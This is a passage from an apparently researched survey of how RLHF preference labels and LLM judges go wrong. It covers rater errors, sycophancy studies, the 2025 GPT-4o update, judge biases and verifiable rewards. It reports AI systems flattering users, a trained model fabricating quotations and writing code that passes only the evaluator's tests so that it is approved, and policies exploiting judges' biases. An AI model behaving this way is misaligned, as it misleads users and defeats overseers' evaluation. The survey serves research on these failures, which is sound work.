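| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Raters reported the fewest factual errors where the researchers found the most. Each row covers so few answers that the researchers' own figures have margins of error of around 10 points. The researchers also acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

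Lack of time is a likelier explanation for the missed errors than inattention. The instructions told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid £0.60 per pair of answers and the median rater earned over £13 an hour, which leaves less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues found far more mistakes when they read the answers more closely, so extra care would have helped, although the experiment does not separate the effects of time and expertise. The evidence against inattention comes from an earlier experiment with the same kind of raters, in which the researchers deliberately included answers to a different question and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time. The researchers expect that trained raters with better incentives would solve part of the problem.

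Hiring more raters of the same kind could make the combined verdict miss more errors. The earlier experiment used the most common verdict of four raters. If each rater has an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, and a two-two split counts as half, the combined verdict catches only 22% of errors, and with a hundred raters it would catch almost none.

Noticing an error may not change the preference much either. A separate group of raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 using their own criteria. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive answers also scored higher (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. The paper offers tentative evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. At the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2 chat model was more assertive than Cohere's Command models, but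 the models differ in many other ways, and two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere.

### Answers that match the user's view

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was 1 if the first reply had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a weight α for each feature in

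P(first reply chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which reply the rater chose. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

That is a small effect on one label, but training can magnify it. A 56% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would give the agreeable reply 11 times as often as an otherwise equal one.

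The workers who made these labels were the users in the conversations, so a reply that matched the user's view matched their own. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test with crowdworkers who were not the user. For each of 266 misconceptions, five people compared a reply that corrected the user and explained why with a reply that agreed persuasively. The researchers had selected the agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, so it was much more convincing than a typical one.

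Raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers used non-experts and did not let them look anything up, to imitate people supervising a model in a field they do not know. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the same people would have done with a search engine and more time.

The preference model used to train Claude 2, which had learned helpfulness from human labels, made similar errors. It scored a reply that agreed with the user's misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It still favoured the agreeing reply over a correction with an explanation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Training Claude 2 against this model increased some kinds of sycophancy, such as repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers instead sampled up to 32 replies and kept the one the preference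 model scored highest, two of the three kinds they measured decreased. The policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that preference labels are only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far replies in three datasets validated the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply validated the user more than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries.

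The agreeable reply was often the better one because the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of raters partly explain these differences. If so, developers can reduce the bias by changing how they collect labels.

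In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. However, all three models were trained with DPO or a similar method, which learns from a fixed set of pairs. This training did not involve searching for answers that a reward model would overrate, a process that is likely to make a small bias grow. The example answers could also have passed on sycophancy from other chat models that had gone through preference training.

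### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike paid raters, who compare answers, a product's users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply in their own conversation, without training or instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward signal for an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

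According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes in a GPT-4o update together weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. The case is therefore evidence about user ratings, but it provides little evidence about whether paid raters would have taught the same behaviour.

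User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and it did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

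### Following one task from label to policy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately, before and after training. In the main task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already established the right answer.

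1. *Labels.* The researchers used two existing sets of human judgments. One contained 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena. The other contained 8,525 judgments of arguments on this kind of question, from people who had been free to take as long as they liked.
2. *Reward model.* They trained one reward model on each set. Neither saw the official answers.
3. *Policy.* They took a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had learned to imitate example arguments, and trained it with reinforcement learning against each reward model in turn.
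4. *Evaluation.* New evaluators read arguments from the model before and after training, without knowing which was which, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

The researchers hired 45 evaluators on Upwork and kept 35 after a ten-question trial, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They earned $3 for each correct judgment and $1.50 for each incorrect one.

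The researchers ran a second task on programming problems. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing each problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Ten students with Python experience, out of 20 hired, then had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Measure | Questions, Chatbot Arena labels | Questions, untimed labels | Programming |
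|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | barely any | barely any | barely any |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

If correctness stayed the same in the Chatbot Arena version, almost all the extra approval went to wrong answers. Let w be the change in approvals of wrong answers and c the change in approvals of correct ones, both as percentages of all answers. Approvals rose by 9.4 points, so w + c = 9.4. Approving a wrong answer adds an error and approving a correct one removes an error, so the 7.4-point rise in errors means w − c = 7.4. This gives w = 8.4 and c = 1.0. With the untimed labels, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers per hundred and about 5 fewer correct ones.

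The trained models became better at arguing for their answers but not at choosing them. Both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and that model could switch from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained model kept to one side. When asked about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but failed simple tests less often. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

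A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards.

Error rates rose for most evaluators (76% in the Chatbot Arena version, 71% with the untimed labels and 90% in programming), so a few easily misled evaluators cannot explain the result. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, taking the majority vote of five evaluators would have reduced the error rate from 43% to 37% before training on the untimed labels, but increased it from 59% to 66% after training.

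More time would probably have helped the evaluators. A passage of this length takes about a quarter of an hour to read at normal speed, and people without a time limit had been able to settle on the official answers. But the labelers who produced the second set of training labels had no time limit either, and the policy trained on their judgments still misled the new evaluators. Those labelers had judged arguments written by humans and by GPT-4, not the ones this policy would learn to write. Within their time limit, the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' ability. Both policies were also small, so the effect could be larger or smaller in current models.

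### Finding raters who know more

One remedy is to send each question to someone who can judge it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four raters who were each reliable in a different part of a task. They adapted the Bradley-Terry formula to

P(A over B) = σ(b · (r(A) − r(B))),

where b is the rater's reliability on that particular pair. A rater with b close to 0 is guessing. Choosing the most reliable rater for each comparison raised a simulated walker's reward from 259 to 890, compared with choosing raters at random. But the program knew every rater's reliability, which a developer would have to estimate. A workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, similarly adds an estimate of the rater's knowledge to the formula, and reports reward models that give more weight to factual accuracy.

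The simulation's formula describes raters who can't tell which answer is better more accurately than raters who have been persuaded that the worse one is right. For any positive b, the better answer wins at least half the time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers after the model was trained, and no positive b produces that.

### Giving raters a model's critique

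A model can also help raters by pointing out possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's labelers looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles. People had written some of the summaries and deliberately hidden a flaw in them. Labelers working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and those who saw up to eight critiques from a model found it 45% of the time. The labelers had no time limit, so extra time alone does not solve the problem, although the instructions told them to read only as much of the text as they needed.

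With help, the raters also gave the model's own summaries lower scores, an average of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the raters were not just accepting bad criticism.

OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than the model did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the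 difficulty of the bugs.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the score 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low scores to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates the benefit somewhat, because the 24% covers only flagged answers.

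The critic also invented bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone, but their reviews were no more complete than the critic's.

A rater with this kind of help is already a partly automated judge. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, most of the assisted labelers' critiques came from the model, and the labelers edited only 15% of the ones they used. CriticGPT's contractors mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added their own. When every rater works from the same critic, all of them are more likely to miss a flaw that it fails to flag. AI judges also have several of the same weaknesses as people. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones that could make RLHF worse. They did not train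 a policy on the assisted labels to test this.

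## Studies of automated judges since 2023: where they err

An AI judge is easier to test than a person because researchers can show it the same pair of answers thousands of times, with the answers swapped, padded or relabelled, and it does not remember or get tired. Later studies followed the approach of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Its MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs.

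The researchers defined agreement between GPT-4 and humans as the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a random question. They defined agreement between two different people the same way. GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders, and if it picked a different answer after the swap, the researchers recorded a tie. These results are for the first part of each question.

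| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Chance | 33% | 50% |

On the second part, two people agreed with each other slightly more often than GPT-4 agreed with a person when ties counted (67% to 66%). The commonly quoted 85% figure leaves out more than a third of the comparisons. It also depends on which models are compared, since agreement ranged from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

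GPT-4 may agree with people more often than they agree with each other because it makes fewer random errors. Under the independent-error model, 81% agreement between people means each person is right 89% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% agreement with people implies it is right about 94% of the time. GPT-4 would also agree with people often if it shared their biases. When someone disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

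By the same arithmetic, even a perfect judge would agree with one of these people only 89% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench. All of them agreed with people between 79% and 85% of the time, so the test hardly shows three years of progress.

Norman and colleagues prefer a measure that corrects for chance, Cohen's kappa:

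κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench reportedly has a κ of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop, since 85% agreement on two equally common options gives a κ of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out and κ apparently includes. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement with ties counted, which gives a κ of 0.49.

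Progress is much easier to see where one answer is objectively correct. In 2023, GPT-4 was misled by the answers it was judging and accepted a wrong one in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics problems, some of which it could solve when asked separately. When it first solved each problem alone and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed in only 3 of 20. *JudgeBench* (2024) collected harder pairs of answers, with one objectively correct answer in each, and a judge built on GPT-4o chose correctly 57% of the time, barely better than chance. On the same benchmark, with a different prompt, Norman and colleagues measured 67% for GPT-4o and 96% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

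### Position

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, favoured whichever answer came first 30% of the time and whichever came second 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent only 24% of the time. The test was hard, because people might not have been able to tell some of these answers apart either. Lee and colleagues also found position bias in their PaLM 2 judges, especially the smallest.

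Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half. The results ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083. Order can still affect a judge with a low score, because opposite biases cancel out. A judge that always picks the answer shown first on a fifth of pairs and the one shown second on another fifth would score zero.

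Position bias also varies with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 on MT-Bench, but *Tampered ML* (2026) found that it had one of the most visible position effects when choosing between a machine learning study's original design and a version with a planted flaw. When it picked the sound design in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw in 92% of cases, so it was not guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.041 on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose the same position in both orders on 795 pairs of summaries, and chose the second position on 794 of them.

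Prompt layout may explain part of this variation. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second position by 3.6 to 1 in one layout and the first by 52 to 1 in the other.

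Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't detect a difference in quality. The support is indirect, since pairs whose verdicts reversed when the order was swapped were hardly more alike than the others. Verdicts that held in both orders were coherent, though. When a judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairings of three summaries, its choices formed a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) at most 1.7% of the time.

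Several remedies exist:

- Running each pair in both orders and treating a reversal as a tie removes the bias, but doubles the cost. It can also discard correct verdicts, which may be why it lowered three models' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on deliberately misleading pairs in *Judging the Judges* (2026).
- *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) predicts from a model's internal activations, during a single pass, whether a swap would change its verdict. This could limit the second pass to doubtful pairs.
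- Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal" and made them reflect on each criterion separately. Together these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. However, a judge that called every pair equal would never disagree with itself, so the figure does not show that the judges became better at picking the winner.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of every item, which made the answers longer without adding information. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

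In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary initially won 74% of decided comparisons. The researchers then had a program count the words in each summary and report to the model how far the summary was from a target length, until the summary complied. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from about 13 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a longer summary can cover more of the article.

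*Judging the Judges* separates a preference for length from a preference for completeness by comparing answers with padded versions of themselves, and complete answers with truncated ones. Three of five judges, including a Llama model, tended to prefer the padded version, GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude tended to prefer the shorter version. All five chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge, because correcting for a bias toward long answers would increase the error of a judge that already favors short ones.

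Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between answer length and verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. The result is encouraging, but it covers one prompt and one set of ordinary answers, and a policy in training can produce much stranger ones.

### A model's own answers

A judge's preference for its own answers, usually called *self-preference*, is harder to establish, because a good judge may also write good answers. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the models showed self-preference.

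Later studies compare the judge's scores with an outside standard. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that without human scores, researchers may report self-preference when the other models' answers are just worse. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted reference score from the score a judge gives its own answer. *UDA* (2025) uses other judges as the standard. On one benchmark, it found that judges ranged from underrating themselves by 38% to overrating themselves by 90%.

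*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank each other's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every judge did this, including the two whose answers the panel ranked last. Neither the order of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained this.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a different result by removing writing style from the test. Their models made selections instead of writing text, and judges that did not know whose selection they were scoring showed no self-preference. When the researchers labelled selections of equal quality as the judge's own or another's, scores rose for "self" and fell for "other", whether or not the label was true. The two results are compatible if judges mainly favour a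 familiar style, which medical answers have and bare selections lack. In that case, hiding the author's name would not remove the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger preference where the judge recognised its own output, but the bias remained when the researchers compared outputs equally familiar to the judge.

The effect of self-preference on preference labels depends on which models wrote the answers. If both answers in a pair come from the same policy, a fixed bonus for that policy's answers cancels, since only the gap between scores matters, but the bonus does not cancel in a dataset such as UltraFeedback, which compares answers from different models. A bias toward a certain style can also distort comparisons within one policy, because some of its answers have more of that style than others.

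### Consistent and wrong

A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict each time it sees a pair in the same order, but if the order is random it is right only half the time. Norman and colleagues found a weaker form of this problem in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored above 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect, but had position biases of 0.192 and 0.125.

High repeatability was also partly due to the settings. The researchers ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable word at each step, so repeated runs should be almost identical. Earlier work they cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Neither figure measures whether the verdicts are right. Zheng and colleagues found that three worked examples raised GPT-4's consistency when the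 order of the answers was swapped from 65% to 77.5%, but they warned that its verdicts might not be more accurate and left the examples out of their main tests.

### Are AI labels less noisy and more biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. On this view, human data is harder to collect and filter but ultimately more reliable, while AI data is easier to start with but can affect the model in unintended ways.

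The claim that human raters are noisier than AI judges has good support. In AlpacaFarm, people's judgments varied far more than GPT-4's. Evidence that AI judges favor their own outputs and padded answers also fits the claim that they are biased.

The claim that human labels have low bias is much weaker. Raters as a group have favoured confident answers and missed the errors in them, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. Human labels may have low bias when the answers are short, simple and possible for raters to check.

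AI labels can also be noisy. Zarei and colleagues found that judges' verdicts reversed with the order of the answers on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. Suppose a developer shows each pair to one of these judges once, in random order. Where one answer is better, the judge will get about half of the pairs with reversing verdicts wrong, so position alone corrupts about 12% of labels at the lowest reversal rate and 26% at the highest. OpenAI's raters were each wrong about 17% of the time under the independent-error model, but the summaries in the newer test were probably harder to tell apart, so the AI judges were not necessarily worse. Position bias acts as noise when the order is random, but if the developer always put the newer model's answer first, it would bias the whole dataset.

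Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ALTRA-TEST*. They repeatedly drew three or more human labels for each item, replaced one with a model's label, and checked whether agreement within the group fell by more than a small margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35.3%), or in 95 (47.3%) when each judge used its best prompt. Agreement rose in many of the passing cases, as it would if the model made fewer random errors than the person it replaced. In most combinations, though, the model's labels differed too much from the shared human judgment. Either noise or bias can make a model fail, but a model that shares the group's bias can still pass.

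Lambert's rule therefore seems to depend more on the number of judges than on whether they are people or models. When a hundred raters label a dataset, their quirks partly cancel and so act as noise, whereas a single model's quirks affect every label in the same direction. The difference shrinks if five people supply half the labels, as they did for WebGPT, or if a developer mixes judges from different companies. Mixing helps less if the models learned the same preferences from similar training data.

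### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Besides the experiment in which people failed to notice a swapped answer, Wu ran a version with fifteen AI judges from eight providers. Each judge compared 200 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset and explained each choice. After each explanation, the experimenter attributed the other choice to the judge ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked for more detail.

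Nine of the fifteen judges accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. People had missed 91% of swaps, but the comparison is unfair to them because the judges' first answers stayed in the conversation, while the human participants could not look back at theirs.

Some judges seem to have relied on that record. When their first message contained only the letter of the chosen reply, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected almost every time. Acceptance was also more common when a judge's first preference had been weak.

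In another condition, the experimenter stated the judge's choice correctly but pressed the judge to change it. The thirteen models for which this test was sound gave up their original choice at a median rate of 91.4%.

These rates are weak evidence about the quality of existing datasets, because an ordinary label comes from a single call with no follow-up. They matter for procedures that question a judge about its verdict. If a developer asks a judge to reconsider and it changes its answer, the cause may be pressure from the question rather than a better reading of the replies.

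### Averaging scores and naming the criterion

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested cheap ways to improve a judge on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four answers per question, one of them correct or clearly best. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the best answer scores higher than the other three. They used 1,753 questions about facts, relevance, mathematics, exact instructions and safety.

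Nearly all the improvement came from averaging eight scores per answer and adding a sentence on what matters for that type of question, such as whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 85.8%, 13.5 percentage points above the baseline, at 1.3 times the cost. This result came from a smaller, cheaper model than GPT-5.4, which reached 83.6% with both changes.

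Averaging eight independent scores reduces random variation by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, but does not reduce bias. Much of the gain here apparently came from breaking ties. With a single score per answer, GPT-5.4 was right on 71.7% of questions and tied on 20.4%, and ties counted as failures. With eight scores, it was right on 81.5% and tied on 4.5%. Among questions without a tie, its accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, presumably because the questions that had previously tied were harder. If every tie had been between the right answer and one rival, tossing a coin would have raised the original accuracy to 81.9%. Some ties must have had worse odds than that, so averaging probably did better than a coin toss, but perhaps not by much.

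The added sentence alone raised accuracy by 3.0 points, with the main gains in mathematics (12.0 points) and safety (3.3 points). Lail and Markham fixed the wording before collecting data, so they could not have adjusted it to fit the results. But the method requires knowing each question's category, which the benchmark provides but a developer with a mixed set of user requests would have to work out.

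A judge's probabilities can break ties without repeated calls. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability that the judge gave it, much as Lee and colleagues had done. When the judge simply wrote down a score, it tied 14.7% of about 61,000 pairs and chose the preferred answer 75.4% of the time. The weighted average eliminated the ties, and the judge chose the preferred answer 76.7% of the time.

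Letting that judge reason first lowered the figure to 73.5% and made labelling about fifteen times slower. On 88% of prompts, the judge put all its probability on a single score for every criterion and both answers after reasoning, which removed the information about close calls. Anthropic had seen the same overconfidence in 2022. Reasoning still helps when the judge has to work something out. It was the best single strategy for three models on the misleading pairs in *Judging the Judges*, and it reduced GPT-4's failures on mathematics from 14 to 6 out of 20.

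### Why a better score may not mean better training

Melikidze and colleagues labelled their training data with Qwen 3 235B, a general model given a written prompt. In early experiments, training on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a specialised reward model with eight billion parameters, produced significantly worse models, even though Skywork scored higher than Qwen on RewardBench 2. The researchers mention this only briefly and give no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

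Another of their results shows the same gap between benchmarks and training. One method, which used no judge, paired an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model and always labelled the large model's answer as better. Of the ten datasets compared, this one gave the policy its largest average gain under DPO, 0.137, compared with 0.046 for randomly chosen pairs with AI labels. It also produced the worst reward model, which gained 0.100 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.278. However, much of the policy's gain came from a test scored by an AI judge, and the method did much less well with two alternatives to DPO.

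Accuracy on benchmark pairs does not measure the gaps between scores, which affect training, and it counts random and systematic errors alike. A judge that is wrong on 5% of pairs, but always because it trusts invented sources, can do more harm than one that is wrong at random on 15%. The two answers in a benchmark pair also often come from different models and differ clearly in quality, while during training a judge compares answers from the same policy, which may be nearly equal in quality.

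Benchmarks also rank the same judges differently. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, partly because MT-Bench scores are so close that small differences change the order.

### Related models, and policies that learn to please the judge

Developers often use the same company's models to write example answers, label preferences and grade the resulting model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data written by a model related to the judge. The bias was stronger for smaller trained models and harder to detect on subjective questions, which have no right answer to check the verdict against. This bias casts some doubt on tests such as Zephyr's, in which GPT-4 graded a model trained on GPT-4's preferences. An unrelated judge or a group of people is a better check.

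Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because it trains the policy towards whatever the judge rewards. Zheng and colleagues devised the padded lists that fooled GPT-3.5 themselves, but a policy that tries thousands of variations can find such a weakness without anyone looking for it. A judge with little noise makes this easier because it rewards the same flaw every time. The judge's scores then rise whether or not the answers improve, and a test with the same judge does not reveal the difference.

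*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure towards others, so a developer who penalises length still has to check for other biases the policy may exploit.

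## 2024 to 2026: rubrics, checkable answers and judges inside training

A policy in training tends to learn to produce whatever its judge overrates, whether the judge is a person or a model. Since 2024, developers have relied less on a single verdict about which of two answers is better. They use programs to check answers where possible. Elsewhere, they give the judge a list of criteria for each prompt or train it to write its own. People now do less of the comparing and more of the supporting work, such as writing the criteria.

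### Saving people for the hard pairs

A developer can get more from human comparisons by choosing more carefully which pairs people compare. *Routing* sends a pair to a person only if the person's label is likely to be better than the AI judge's. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human and AI labels together without considering which pairs each judge was good at, and saw no gain.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a fifth of pairs are hard, and the AI judge is wrong on 5% of the easy pairs and 40% of the hard ones, while people are wrong on 17% of each. The costs use Lee and colleagues' 2023 prices.

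| Who labels the pairs | Wrong labels | Average cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| The AI judge | 12% | $0.06 |
| People | 17% | $0.67 |
| People label the hard fifth, the AI judge the rest | 7% | $0.18 |
| People label a random fifth, the AI judge the rest | 13% | $0.18 |

Good routing beats either judge alone. Random routing triples the cost of the AI labels and makes them slightly worse.

The developer therefore has to recognise hard pairs before paying anyone to label them. A pair can be flagged as hard if the judge's verdict reverses with the order of the answers, or if its probability is close to 50%. Neither sign appears when the judge is wrong with high confidence, for instance because it always treats an invented source as real. To find such errors, the developer also has to send some high-confidence pairs for labelling.

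*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) chose pairs for a different purpose, to find the better of two models with few human judgments. It ranked prompts by how much the two models' answers differed and showed raters the most different pairs first, so that they would judge fewer ties. That order may suit training less well, because Wu's experiments suggest that a reward model learns distinctions from close pairs that it cannot learn from clear ones.

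### Answers that a program can check

Many problems in mathematics have a known final answer, and a developer can test a computer program by running it. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, calls training on such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). It keeps the usual objective and replaces the reward model with a checking function v:

E[v(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where v = 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

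The researchers used about 30,000 prompts. For school and competition mathematics, a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the correct one. For other prompts, the program checked whether the response met a stated constraint, such as a minimum length.

The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(v/β). If v/β is 4, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time before training would solve it 86% of the time afterwards. But every correct answer gets the same reward, so the relative probabilities of correct answers stay the same as in the starting model, even if some are clearer than others.

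In the smaller of the two final models the report compares, this training raised scores on the three targeted tests by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The average over all tests rose only 0.4 points, and the safety score fell 1.7 points. The model had already gone through preference training, so the checks supplemented preference labels. Adding a reward model's score to the check gave worse and noisier results than the check alone. Over-optimisation also occurred, since policies that drifted further from the starting model usually had lower average test scores.

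The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on checks much more heavily. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero from a pretrained model without first showing it example answers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs and retraining them took more computing power.

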